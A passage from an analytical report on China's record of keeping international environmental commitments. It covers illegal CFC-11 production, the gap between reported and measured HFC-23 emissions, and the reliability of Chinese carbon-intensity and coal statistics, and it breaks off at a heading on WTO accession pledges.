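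- A third site, in Bo'ai county in Henan, held two sets of equipment, about 70 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 13 tonnes of CFC-11 when officials closed it in May 2019.

By October 2019, one case was in court, the five suspects in the second were on bail, and police had arrested two people in the third. China had not yet reported a verdict in any of them.

Some of the changes were more lasting. The ministry set up testing laboratories and gave portable detectors to the provinces, and a group of licensed chemical producers offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity. In September 2019 the ministry clarified that the ban on production without a permit also covers chemicals that China has phased out, for which no permits exist. The wording had apparently been unclear on this point. China also told the other members that it would finish revising its main regulation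 on ozone-depleting substances in 2020, but the revision did not come until January 2024. It raised penalties substantially and added new offences.

Independent measurements show that emissions fell. Chipperfield and colleagues report that global emissions dropped by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019. Eastern China emitted about 5.0 ± 1.0 Gg in 2019, which was 10 ± 3 Gg less than in 2014–2017 and also below the recalculated 7.2 ± 1.5 Gg for 2008–2012. The panel expects the episode to delay the recovery of the ozone layer by only 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica.

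Some illegal production may have stopped before anyone exposed it in 2018, so the crackdown may not deserve all the credit. Producers often make another gas, CFC-12, along with CFC-11, and CFC-12 emissions from eastern China fell suddenly around 2016. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride there rose from 6.0 ± 1.4 Gg in 2011–2012 to 10 ± 2 Gg in 2014–2017, then began falling around 2017. Central environmental inspection teams were touring the provinces in those years and might have closed some of the workshops, but this is a guess. Global CFC-11 emissions stayed high until 2018, so exposure probably sped up a decline that had already begun.

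### Why inspectors found so little

The two sites closed in 2018 contained 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11, all of it in Henan. This is less than half a percent of the extra 7,000 tonnes that eastern China was emitting each year. A tonne of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material, yields at most about 0.89 tonnes of CFC-11. Even if all the raw material at these two sites and a third had been converted, the total would have been around 260 tonnes, still far short of 7,000.

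| Quantity | Tonnes of CFC-11 |
|---|---|
| Finished product at the two sites closed in 2018 | 29.9 |
| Finished product at all three sites | 42.9 |
| Most that the three sites could have made from the raw material found there | about 220 |
| Rise in eastern China's yearly emissions (Rigby and colleagues) | 7,000 ± 3,000 |

Part of the explanation is that a seizure captures only the stock on hand that day. Ten workshops with as much stock as the one in Henan could have supplied 7,000 tonnes a year if each sold and replaced its stock about every two weeks.

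But production must have been well above emissions, because new foam holds most of its gas for years. According to UNEP's *CFC-11*, a treaty panel of technical experts estimated that undisclosed producers worldwide made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year in 2013–2018. If China made half of the lower figure, each of fifty workshops would have had to sell its entire stock about once a month. Either there were many more workshops than China reported, or some of them were much larger.

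The producers also had time to shut down before the national campaign began in August 2018, since the first study had come out in May and EIA's report in early July. Equipment small enough to fit behind a seafood workshop is easy to dismantle. The campaign was also better suited to catching users than producers, because its officers mainly tested foam makers and the firms that blend chemicals for them. Inspectors found little, and emissions still fell by 2019, as would be expected if most producers had shut down on their own.

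Local officials may also have warned firms or played down what they found, as some had done with air pollution, or Beijing may have published less than it knew. China itself reported the counts of inspections and seizures, and outsiders can't check them. In 2021 EIA still complained that the Chinese enforcement data didn't match its own findings or explain the scale of the emissions. The three sites account for too little of the gas to show what the other sites were like, though Yang takes their small size as a sign that there was no widespread return to CFC production.

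### Could old foam explain the rise?

In 2018, the treaty's technical experts thought it unlikely that the extra CFC-11 had leaked from foam made before the ban. Such a leak would not have breached the treaty. Feng Hao reports their calculation that releasing 13,000 tonnes a year would be like scrapping 13 million large refrigerators every year from 2013. Montzka and colleagues added that a wave of emissions from demolished buildings should have started in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but US emissions had been falling.

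Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, modelled the gas in foam and other products from manufacture to disposal. They found that changes in leakage from old products could have contributed to the rise in emissions in 2014–2018, which would mean that earlier estimates of illegal production were too high. One referee wrote in the public review of an earlier draft that the evidence did not clearly justify this conclusion. The journal published a revised version in September 2025.

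Even if Liu, Duan and colleagues are right, their argument lowers the estimate of illegal production but not to zero. Leaks from old foam also don't easily explain why emissions fell so quickly. In their reply to the referees, they put China's total emissions at 11 Gg in 2017 and 10 Gg in 2019. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan indicate a much larger drop in eastern China alone. Another published estimate that they cite, for the whole country, shows a smaller fall than the station measurements do, from 13.9 ± 2.4 to 10.9 ± 1.7 Gg, so the size of the drop is open to some dispute. But leaking foam would not account for the workshops that police found, or for the CFC-11 in foam that companies were making in 2018.

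Weak local enforcement and deliberate evasion by private firms best explain the illegal production. The firms hid their equipment in disused buildings and mixed the gas into blends that nobody was testing. The central government made this easier by supervising the raw material poorly and keeping penalties low, but it acted quickly once it had names and places. Its denunciation of EIA is some evidence that it wanted to limit embarrassment, but very little evidence that it had wanted the production.

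### What remains untraced

Perhaps half of the global rise still has no known source. The stations in South Korea and Japan mainly detect emissions from eastern China, where about 35% of the country's population lives, so some of the rest may have come from elsewhere in China. It may also have come from countries without suitable stations nearby. Science News reported that the network behind the 2019 study did not extend to Africa, South America or other parts of Asia. Some of the illegal gas may also have left China inside foam or chemical blends, a possibility EIA raised in *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

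More recent measurements of CFC-12 are encouraging. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,814 readings taken at three Chinese stations in 2024 and found that the country's emissions had fallen by 72%, from 12.7 ± 2.2 Gg in 2016 to 3.6 ± 0.8 Gg in 2024. Because CFC-12 is often produced alongside CFC-11, a large revival of the illegal trade would probably have shown up in CFC-12 emissions.

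These readings come from inside China, so they are less independent than those from Jeju or Hateruma. However, the Chinese figure is 22.6% of the world total, which implies global emissions of only about 16 Gg. That total leaves limited room for a large hidden source anywhere. Nobody has traced the other 77.4% to particular countries, and much of it could be legal leakage from old equipment.

The treaty relied mainly on governments to report their own production, and those reports did not reveal the breach. Scientists outside the treaty's reporting system made the problem public five years after emissions began rising in 2013. In 2019, China said it would start monitoring ozone-depleting gases in its air in 2022. The treaty's members moved more slowly to expand monitoring in the rest of the world, approving $400,000 in 2024 to assess possible sites for new stations.

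## HFC-23: reported destruction against measured emissions

HFC-23 (trifluoromethane), a powerful greenhouse gas, comes mostly from large chemical plants that Chinese regulators know about, unlike CFC-11, whose makers ran small workshops that inspectors struggled to find. China reports that these plants destroy nearly all of their HFC-23, but air measurements in South Korea show several times more escaping than China reports.

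### A waste gas and the price of destroying it

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as non-stick coatings. Factories make HCFC-22 by replacing some of the chlorine in chloroform with fluorine. When the reaction goes too far, it produces HFC-23 instead. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), by the treaty's scientific panel, reports that a plant generates 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. The gas stays in the air for about 228 years, and over a century one tonne warms the planet as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

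Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that a properly run incinerator destroys 99.9% of HFC-23 at little cost. But the gas has few buyers, so a plant earns nothing by burning it and can save money by venting it instead.

Between 2003 and 2014, foreign buyers made it profitable to destroy HFC-23. They paid HCFC-22 plants through the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme in which rich countries paid for emission cuts in developing countries. The scheme counted credits in tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant earned more than 10,000 credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it destroyed. At $5 a credit, a plant with a by-product rate of 3% would have earned about $1,500 in credits for each tonne of HCFC-22 it made, on top of the price of the HCFC-22.

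A plant could raise its income from credits by making more HCFC-22 or by running the reaction less carefully. In a 2011 paper in *Climate Policy*, Lambert Schneider examined the projects' own records and found that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

The scheme was wasteful, but it did get HFC-23 destroyed. Plants burned almost 10 Gg a year in 2010 and 2011, mostly in China, and the scheme required outside verification. From 1995 to 2014, the average difference between measured global emissions and the level implied by reports was only 0.7 ± 1.0 Gg a year. The gap opened in 2015, just after the payments ended, and reached about 15 Gg a year within five years.

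Plants may have switched off their incinerators because running them was no longer profitable after the credits ended. But China's planning agency offered plants a smaller subsidy for several years, so their income from destruction did not end immediately. The treaty's technical experts told members in 2025 that any link between the end of the credits and the gap would be speculative.

### What China had promised, before and after September 2021

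Until September 2021, no treaty obliged China to destroy HFC-23. Its domestic programme for doing so was part of a plan to phase out HCFC production with money from the Multilateral Fund. Under this plan, China reported that it had kept 45% of the HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production out of the air in 2015, 93% in 2016, 98% in 2017 and 99.8% in 2018. If those figures were false, China misinformed the fund and may have broken the terms of its funding agreement, but the venting itself did not violate any treaty.

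Governments added the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016 to phase down HFCs, the family of gases that had replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals. A separate clause requires countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" when it forms during the production of HCFCs or other HFCs. China accepted the amendment in 2021, and it took effect there on 15 September that year. China's environment ministry banned plants from releasing HFC-23 directly, starting the same day, according to IGSD (2024), an American environmental policy institute. Plants must install storage or take other measures against sudden releases, and must pause production if neither the incinerator nor the storage is working.

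Since that date, emitting HFC-23 from a plant that makes HCFCs or HFCs has been a breach if the plant could practicably have destroyed it, but emissions from permitted uses, such as etching computer chips, are allowed. The amendment also requires governments to report emissions for each facility, so reporting a figure that is far too low is itself a failure, even if nobody can identify the source of the gas.

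"Practicable" is vague, so China could argue about its meaning. In projects that the Multilateral Fund supports, it means a plant's HFC-23 emissions should not exceed 0.1% of the weight of the HCFC or HFC it makes. China would find it hard to defend a much looser reading, because it had already reported destroying 99.8% of the gas in 2018 and its own ministry has ordered plants to stop production rather than vent the gas.

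### What the measurements show

*Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) was the first paper to compare the cuts reported under the new Chinese and Indian programmes with atmospheric measurements. If both countries had cut emissions as they reported, global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Instead they rose, reaching a record 15.9 ± 0.9 Gg in 2018. Stanley and colleagues concluded that the reported cuts had probably not fully happened, or that factories were making a lot of HCFC-22 without reporting it.

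That study covered the whole world and could not show which country was responsible. Hyeri Park and colleagues identified the country in 2023, using measurements from the Gosan station in South Korea and the same kind of plume analysis that had located the CFC-11 emissions. They found that eastern China had emitted an average of 7.2 ± 0.4 Gg of HFC-23 a year in 2015–2019, when China was reporting that its destruction of the gas had become almost complete.

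*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) extended both sets of measurements to 2023. Emissions from eastern China averaged 5.1 ± 0.6 Gg a year in 2021–2023, close to the 5.8 ± 0.6 Gg of 2015. Measurements from a station in Guangzhou, run by a Chinese institute, give a less precise estimate of 6.7 ± 3.1 Gg for 2021–2022, consistent with the Korean data.

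The table shows the calculation for 2023, using the scientific panel's figures. The world's total generation is China's generation divided by its 79% share, and China's destruction is its reported generation minus its reported emissions.

| HFC-23 in 2023 (Gg) | World | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generated at plants, as reported | about 24 | 19.3 |
| Destroyed, used or stored, as reported | 23 | about 18.4 |
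| Emissions that the reports imply | 1.4–2.8 | 0.9 |
| Emissions measured in the air | 14.2 ± 0.7 | 5.6 ± 0.7 (eastern China only) |
| Unexplained | 11.4–12.8 | at least 4.7 ± 0.7 |

If all the measured gas came from HCFC-22 plants, China kept about 70% of its HFC-23 out of the air in 2023, while its reports implied 95%. Much of the reported destruction was therefore probably real. The panel reached a similar view for 2015–2019, when the global gap was about 4 Gg a year smaller than the amount developing countries reported destroying.

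Known sources of HFC-23 other than HCFC-22 production are too small to explain the gap between China's reported and measured emissions. The treaty's technical experts estimate that these sources emit between 0.6 and 2.7 Gg a year worldwide. Even if the highest estimate were correct and all of that gas came from eastern China, about 2.9 Gg of the measured emissions would remain, three times what the whole country reported. That would also be far above the 0.1% standard, which would allow only 1.2 Gg for all the HCFC-22 made worldwide in 2023. The calculation could still be wrong if some other process emits much more than estimated. Adam and colleagues leave that possibility open, but the technical experts have looked for such a source and not found one.

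### How much of the gap is China's

Eastern China accounted for 40 ± 10% of the global gap in 2023. A year earlier, the scientific panel had given treaty members a range of 20–50%. By either estimate, the origin of half or more of the gap is unknown. Adam and colleagues calculate that 8.3 ± 1.7 Gg came from outside the area that Gosan monitors.

India and Russia may account for some of the 8.3 Gg. India reported zero emissions in 2021 and 2022 although it has several HCFC-22 plants, and Russia reported about as much as China did in 2021. Neither country's figures can be checked against station measurements. The five producers without recent measurements (India, Russia, Argentina, Mexico and the United States) together reported only about 7% of the world's HFC-23 generation, or roughly 1.7 Gg. Even if they vented all of it, that would explain only about a fifth of the 8.3 Gg. The rest must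 come from unreported production, from Chinese plants too far west or south for Gosan to detect, or from an unknown source. China's true share could therefore be well above 40%.

Other countries' reports are also too low. South Korea emitted 0.23 Gg of HFC-23 in 2023 and western Japan 0.10 Gg, while each country reported less than 0.01 Gg to the treaty's secretariat. Seven countries in north-western Europe together emitted about 0.15 Gg, but their latest reports total 0.02 Gg. Some of these errors are proportionally larger than China's, which suggests that the usual accounting methods miss leaks or minor sources everywhere. A few leaks or other industrial uses could explain these small amounts, but that explanation is much less plausible for China's nearly 5 Gg.

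### From Bangkok to Kigali

The treaty's members argued over the gap at their 2024 annual meeting in Bangkok. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers United Nations environmental talks, reported in its *Summary report, 27 October* (2024) that the United States and Canada proposed a decision noting "with concern" the high emissions from eastern China. The proposed decision asked the countries concerned to carry out their HFC-23 obligations and investigate why their reports differed from the measurements.

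China proposed its own text, which treated the gap as a worldwide research problem, invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to describe their accounting methods voluntarily, and called for an expert task force to write guidelines. The Chinese delegation called the American draft "unscientific" and "disrespectful", and complained that it "framed a global issue as the problem of one party". The American delegate replied that the requests were not mandatory and that members had to look closely at regional data.

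A working group met six times to merge the drafts and finished on the last evening. The final decision encourages countries to study the gap, invites them to monitor the air, and asks those with HCFC-22 plants to submit their methods by March 2025 "on a voluntary basis". According to the bulletin's summary, it does not single out eastern China. China fairly pointed out that more than half of the gap could not be traced to it, but the decision made no one responsible for explaining the best-documented part of the problem.

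The same dispute came up again in Nairobi in November 2025, when one delegation wanted the expert panels to provide more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China since 2015. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records strong disagreement over whether to name a region but does not identify the speakers. Members removed the wording that named the region, asked the panels for another analysis, and invited countries to report how much HFC-23 they had generated, captured, destroyed and stored in 2025. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* notes that HFC-23 took up more negotiating time than any other subject.

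In November 2026, members met in Kigali for the amendment's tenth anniversary. Reported and measured emissions still did not match. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that members encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions data from air measurements and asked the scientific panel to do more work. They failed to agree on new monitoring stations, which are the most direct way to find the source of the untraced half of the emissions.

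Chinese officials prefer to talk about another part of the amendment, the targets for HFCs that factories make on purpose. In September 2026, vice environment minister Xu Bijiu said that China had beaten these targets and cut HFC production by the equivalent of more than 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from its baseline, according to Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026). A country could meet all these targets and still vent HFC-23, which Xinhua's article does not mention.

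### Have emissions fallen?

HFC-23 emissions from eastern China fell from 8.0 Gg in 2019 to 6.0 ± 0.7 Gg in 2020 and 4.6 ± 0.5 Gg in 2021. They were 4.9 ± 0.7 Gg in 2022 and 5.6 ± 0.7 Gg in 2023. The net decline since 2019 accounts for most of the fall in global emissions, from 17.3 ± 0.8 Gg in 2019 to about 14 Gg in 2023. Because reported HCFC-22 production grew by 15% over the same years, plants were probably destroying a larger share of their HFC-23 or generating less of it.

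But nearly all of the fall in eastern China came before the treaty duty and the ministry's ban could have had much effect. In the two full years after September 2021, emissions fell no further, and the difference between the measurements and China's reports widened from 3.5 ± 0.5 Gg in 2021 to 4.7 ± 0.7 Gg in 2023. The widening is within the margin of error, but if plants had obeyed the ban, the difference would have shrunk sharply.

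### Who is responsible?

The likely violators are chemical companies, which save money by not running their incinerators. They may also have hidden the violations, since incinerator logs are easy to falsify and the figures Beijing reports abroad come from the plants. In that case, the central government could have passed on false numbers in good faith, at least at first.

That excuse is weaker here than it was for the scattered foam makers. Inside Climate News counts about two dozen Chinese plants that produce HFC-23. They can't be moved or hidden, and many already had incinerators. The environment ministry knew how to monitor a group of that size because it had used inspectors and meters at the 16 suppliers of CFC-11's raw material. It could check HFC-23 in a similar way, with meters on the pipes that carry waste gas to the incinerators. New Chinese rules on HFC-23 were still in draft in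 2025 and nobody was enforcing them, according to Environmental Health News' *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*.

From January 2020, when Stanley and colleagues published their study, Beijing had reason to doubt its figures, and by 2023 published evidence pointed to its eastern provinces. China was less cooperative than it had been over CFC-11, when its delegates admitted weak monitoring within months. In 2024, more than four years after the first HFC-23 study, they were still objecting to a text that named eastern China.

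No public evidence shows that national leaders ordered plants to vent HFC-23, and the ministry's 2021 ban suggests that at least part of the government wanted the venting to stop. Weak enforcement and false reporting by companies are enough to explain the emissions up to 2020. After that, Beijing had a warning, a short list of plants and an affordable way to check them, which comes much closer to knowingly tolerating the emissions than anything in the CFC-11 case. The measurements that established eastern China's emissions were published only in 2023, so emissions from 2024 onward are the better test of what Beijing was willing to accept.

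## Climate targets and the reliability of Chinese energy data

China emits about a third of the world's carbon dioxide (CO2), and most of its climate promises are percentage targets that outsiders can test only with Chinese statistics. Measurements from a station in South Korea could expose the gap in China's HFC-23 reports, but the same method works poorly for CO2 because plants and soils also absorb and release enormous amounts of it.

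### How carbon intensity works

China's main climate measure since 2009 has been carbon intensity, meaning CO2 emissions per unit of gross domestic product (GDP) after removing inflation. It can fall while emissions rise, as long as the economy grows faster than emissions do:

fall in intensity = 1 − (1 + growth in emissions) ÷ (1 + growth in GDP)

Suppose a country produces 100 trillion yuan of output and emits 10 billion tonnes of CO2, a carbon intensity of 100 tonnes per million yuan. Over five years, output grows by 30% and emissions by 7%. Emissions are now 10.7 billion tonnes, or 82.3 tonnes per million yuan, so carbon intensity has fallen by 17.7%. If emissions had grown by 14%, intensity would still have fallen by 12.3%. These two cases are close to the rival accounts of what China did between 2020 and 2025.

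### The pledges and their results

China's climate pledges differ in legal status. Its 2009 pledge, made around the Copenhagen climate conference, was voluntary. The 2015 Paris Agreement is a treaty, but it mostly binds countries to procedures. Each party must submit a national target, take domestic measures aimed at meeting it, and report on progress, but missing the target is not in itself a breach. The targets in China's five-year plans bind Chinese officials but are not commitments to other governments.

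Most of the official results come from the Chinese Government's *First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024) and Chen's (2026) update for other governments, *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress*. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air has calculated China's emissions separately, most recently in *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (2026), and examined the 2021–2025 target in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (2026). Three specialists at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress, a Beijing think tank, replied to this kind of criticism in Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*.

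| Target | Status | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 by 2020 | Voluntary pledge (2009) | 48.4%, according to a 2021 Chinese government white paper |
| Carbon intensity more than 65% below 2005 by 2030 | Paris target | 50.9% by 2021 (Chinese Government) |
| CO2 emissions to peak before 2030 | Paris target | Flat or falling since March 2024 (Myllyvirta) |
| About 25% of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | Paris target | 21.7% in 2025 (Chen) |
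| 1,200 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar power by 2030 | Paris target | 1,840 GW by 2025 (Chen) |
| Forest stock 6 billion cubic metres above 2005 by 2030 | Paris target | 6.49 billion by 2021 (Chinese Government) |
| Carbon intensity down 18% from 2020 to 2025 | Domestic plan | 17.7% officially; 12.4% on the old measure (Myllyvirta) or 13–15% (Dialogue Earth) |
| Greenhouse gas emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035 | Paris target (announced 2025) | Not yet due |

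### Easy targets and hard ones

A target that China meets early may have been too easy, or China may have worked hard to meet it. Analysts can tell which by comparing the target with the trend already under way when China set it.

The forest target was the easiest to meet. China adopted it in 2021, and a survey that year showed that the country had already passed it. China had reached that level through decades of tree planting, but keeping the promise required only that it not lose the trees it had.

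The wind and solar target was also modest, but China made a large effort after setting it. China had about 535 GW in 2020 and needed to add only 67 GW a year to reach 1,200 GW. It was already adding more than 100 GW a year, and in 2025 alone it added over 430 GW. When Japan asked whether China would now raise the target, China replied that it had no plans to do so, according to the UN climate secretariat's *A compilation of questions to – and answers by – China* (UNFCCC, 2026).

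The 2009 pledge is harder to interpret. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out at the time that US government projections already showed China cutting its carbon intensity under existing policies by about as much as it had pledged. But intensity had risen in the years just before 2005, and those policies caused real disruption. In 2010, as an earlier five-year plan was ending, some local governments cut power to factories and even homes to meet their energy targets.

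China may also reach its emissions peak early, partly through effort and partly through circumstance. Myllyvirta estimates that emissions fell by 3.1% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, and by 0.5% over the first nine months. Output from wind, solar and nuclear power grew more than twice as much as total electricity demand. But the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz also reduced oil use, and a slump in construction reduced emissions from steel and cement.

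### The missed target and the new measure

China aimed to cut carbon intensity by 18% between 2020 and 2025, but for years official figures showed it falling behind. In 2024, intensity fell by 3.4% against an official goal of 3.9%, according to statistics bureau figures reported in MTV Lebanon's *China's missed emissions target poses challenge to global climate efforts*. In September 2025, environment minister Huang Runqiu acknowledged that the intensity targets had become "more challenging". Early in 2026, Carbon Brief's *China’s CO2 emissions have now been ‘flat or falling’ for 21 months* put the five-year cut at 12%.

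Missing this target would have made the Paris target for 2030 harder to reach, but it would not have broken a promise to any other country. In March 2026, the new five-year plan reported a cut of 17.7%.

The government had changed what it counted. The old measure covered CO2 from fossil fuels, whether industry burned them or used them as raw materials for chemicals. A note in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* describes the new one as covering "energy activities and industrial production". Myllyvirta takes this to mean that the bureau added CO2 from processes such as cement-making and stopped counting fossil fuels used as raw materials. Both changes help China, because cement output fell by 30% over the five years while the chemical industry grew fast.

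He then checked whether these changes were large enough to explain the new figure. On the old measure, emissions rose by 1,430 million tonnes. Lower cement production reduces that by about 300 million tonnes, and carbon locked into plastics and similar products reduces it by another 100 million, while metals and waste burning add about 60 million. He estimates the resulting rise at about 1,070 million tonnes. The official figures imply a rise of only 690 million, which leaves about 380 million tonnes unexplained. He suspects either an undisclosed exclusion or gaps in the monitoring of the chemical industry.

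The three specialists reply in Dialogue Earth that the new measure is more complete because it brings cement and steel processes under a binding target for the first time. They also warn that nobody can reliably calculate total emissions from an intensity figure, partly because China revises its GDP data. That is a fair caution about the exact size of the gap, but their own estimate for the old measure, 13–15%, also shows China missing the target, and they agree that China publishes too little data.

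China's explanation to other governments has made matters less clear. When Canada asked for details of the new method, China answered that it had expanded the coverage and listed the sources now included, among them raw materials for ammonia and methanol. That list doesn't mention cement and is almost identical to the one in the Chinese Government's December 2024 report, which described the old measure. The answer therefore can't explain how a cut of about 12% became one of 17.7%, and it contradicts the view that the new measure excludes raw materials.

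The choice of measure could decide whether China meets its Paris target. If its carbon intensity was 48.4% below the 2005 level in 2020 and fell by another 12.4% by 2025, it has to fall by a further 22.6% by 2030. If it instead fell by 17.7% between 2020 and 2025, a further 17.6% is enough, which is slightly more than the 17% that the new five-year plan requires. With economic growth of 4.5% a year, emissions would have to fall by about 4% by 2030 in the first case but could rise by about 3% in the second.

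The specialists say this worry is misplaced because other countries will judge the 2030 target by China's national emissions inventory, not by a domestic indicator. They are right as long as China keeps to the definition it gave in 2024. Its next report, due by 31 December 2026 according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, should show whether it does.

The change has a precedent. In 2024 China stopped counting non-fossil energy, and fossil fuels used as raw materials, in its target for energy use per unit of GDP. Yin (2025) called the revised target "no longer challenging" in *China can meet most 2025 climate targets, except carbon intensity goal*. National agencies made both changes, so weak local enforcement can't explain them. Neither change breaks a treaty, and each has a technical rationale. But both came while China was struggling to meet the target, and both made it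 easier to meet.

No outside body can impose a definition, and the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 (COP31) did not change that. Its main agreement collapsed because the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a text without clear references to fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and list guidance on the features of national targets among the unresolved items. Global Times' *With its own climate governance arrears unpaid* (2026) argues that rich countries have to lead on emissions cuts and funding. Whoever is to blame, the collapse was not a breach by China and did not change its existing commitments.

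### Errors in the coal statistics

Doubts about Chinese energy data are much older than this dispute. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (2012), Dabo Guan and colleagues calculated China's emissions for 2010 twice, once from national energy statistics and once from the combined statistics of 30 provinces. The national data gave 7.7 billion tonnes of CO2 and the provincial data gave 9.1 billion. The 1.4 billion tonne difference was more than Japan emitted in a year.

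Either the provincial or the national figures could have been wrong. Provinces may count the same fuel twice when they trade it, and local officials who want to show growth have a reason to exaggerate industrial activity. The national figures could easily omit coal produced by small mines or burned in small factories.

In 2015 China's statistics bureau raised its coal consumption figures for every year since 2000, after a national economic census found coal use that earlier surveys had missed, mainly at small firms. For 2012 the increase was about 600 million tonnes, or 17%. The increase was smaller when measured in energy, because the energy content of a tonne of coal varies. Even so, the revision implied that China had been emitting hundreds of millions of tonnes more CO2 a year than its earlier statistics had suggested.

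The same year, Zhu Liu, Guan and colleagues found an error in the other direction. Coal emissions are calculated by multiplying the amount burned by an emission factor, the CO2 that each tonne releases. Many international databases used standard factors. Liu's team analysed 602 coal samples and data from more than 4,000 Chinese mines, and reported in *Nature* that the emission factor for Chinese coal was about 40% below the standard one, largely because the coal is of poorer quality. They also concluded that China had used 10% more energy than its national statistics showed. The lower factors outweighed the higher energy use, so their estimate of China's emissions in 2013 was 14% below those of leading international inventories.

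These errors do not look like a plan to deceive other countries. The provincial figures that cast doubt on the national ones were also official publications. The 2015 revision became widely known only weeks before the Paris conference, an awkward time for Beijing. It also raised the coal use figures much more for recent years than for 2005, the base year of China's pledge, which made the country's progress on carbon intensity look worse. The error that Liu's team found had led foreigners to overestimate China's emissions.

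Weak statistics and the incentives of local officials explain this history better than central government intent does, but that conclusion applies only to the raw data. The recent changes of method are choices about which data to count, and so far those choices have favoured China.

### Checks from outside

Satellites can test some of these figures indirectly. Coal plants and vehicles also emit nitrogen dioxide, which stays in the air for only hours, so it shows up clearly near its source. In 2006, Hajime Akimoto and colleagues used satellite readings of this gas to examine a puzzling fall in China's reported coal use in the late 1990s. They found that the provincial statistics fitted the readings better than the national ones, an early sign of the error the bureau later corrected. In 2020, Bo Zheng and colleagues used a similar method to estimate that China's CO2 emissions fell by 11.5%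 in the first four months of the Covid-19 pandemic compared with a year earlier.

The method can detect a large change, but it also relies on inventories to convert one gas into the other. It therefore could not settle a dispute over 380 million tonnes, about 3% of China's emissions. China told Canada that its inventory team had compared its figures with CO2 estimates from atmospheric data but found the models too uncertain to use. That position is reasonable for CO2 but less so for industrial gases. The Chinese Government's report gives a treatment rate of 95.5% for HFC-23 in 2020, which air measurements contradict.

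The UN's review is mostly a check on paperwork. Seven experts, from countries including Norway, Japan and Russia, examined China's first biennial transparency report in September 2025 and sent more than 80 written questions, according to *Introduction of Chinese First BTR and Expert Review* by Gao, Ma and colleagues. The experts can ask about methods and missing data, but they don't measure emissions themselves. China's inventory covers only 2005, 2020 and 2021. China says it lacks consistent data for other years, and the Paris rules let developing countries report fewer years.

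Analysts outside the government fill some of the gap. Myllyvirta calculates his estimates independently, but he also uses official fuel figures and commercial data rather than independent measurements. His estimates are still useful because figures for coal, cement, plastics and electricity have to be consistent with each other, so a false total is hard to hide unless many other numbers are false too.

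Fraud by companies is a separate problem. In the national carbon market that China opened in 2021, power plants need a permit for each tonne of CO2 they emit. Plants that did not test their coal had to use a deliberately high emission factor, so a plant could save money with a laboratory report showing a lower one. In 2021 the environment ministry exposed a company in Inner Mongolia that had altered its coal test reports. In March 2022 it publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of offences ranging from faking samples and reports to careless checking.

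In August 2023, China's highest court and top prosecutors made clear that staff of testing and verification firms can face criminal charges for falsifying emissions data, and a regulation that took effect in May 2024 added heavier fines. It looks like firms deliberately evaded the rules and the central government then tried to stop them. The falsified data probably has little effect on China's reported national emissions, because these depend mainly on energy statistics.

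### Is under-promising a kind of reliability?

Critics say that China meets its climate targets because they are so weak. *China*, an assessment by the research group Climate Action Tracker, rates the country's Paris target "highly insufficient" against modelled emission paths for China. The 2035 targets are open to the same criticism. China could reach its new goal of 3,600 GW of wind and solar power by adding 176 GW a year, about 40% of what it added in 2025. Its pledge to cut emissions by 7–10% from their peak doesn't specify the year or level of the peak, so a higher peak would make the target easier to meet.

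Defenders answer that a government is more useful to its partners if it beats modest targets than if it drops bold ones. Lu (2025), in *From Paris to Belém*, writes that China has "consistently delivered" its Paris commitments. Li Shuo of the Asia Society, who is more critical of Beijing, called the 2035 target cautious but saw it as part of a tradition of steady, predictable decisions. The defenders' argument has some merit, since other countries could safely have planned on China having at least 1,200 GW of wind and solar power by 2030. The United States, by contrast, has twice joined and then left the Paris Agreement.

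But keeping shallow promises is weak evidence of how China would treat a deep one. China also does not always manage to set targets that it can beat. Teng Fei, a climate policy researcher at Tsinghua University, told Dialogue Earth that the 17% target for 2030 will be "quite difficult" if electricity demand from sources such as data centres keeps growing. The 18% target for 2025 was difficult too. To its credit, Beijing published figures for several years that showed it falling behind. It then adopted a measure by which it had almost met the target.

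## WTO accession pledges and the record in trade disputes

Other governments could only ask questions when China changed how it counts a climate target, but they can bring a case against it over a trade promise. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which China joined on 11 December 2001, appoints panels to decide what a promise meant and whether a member broke it. Its case files therefore show how China acts after an outside body has ruled against it.

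### What China promised in 2001

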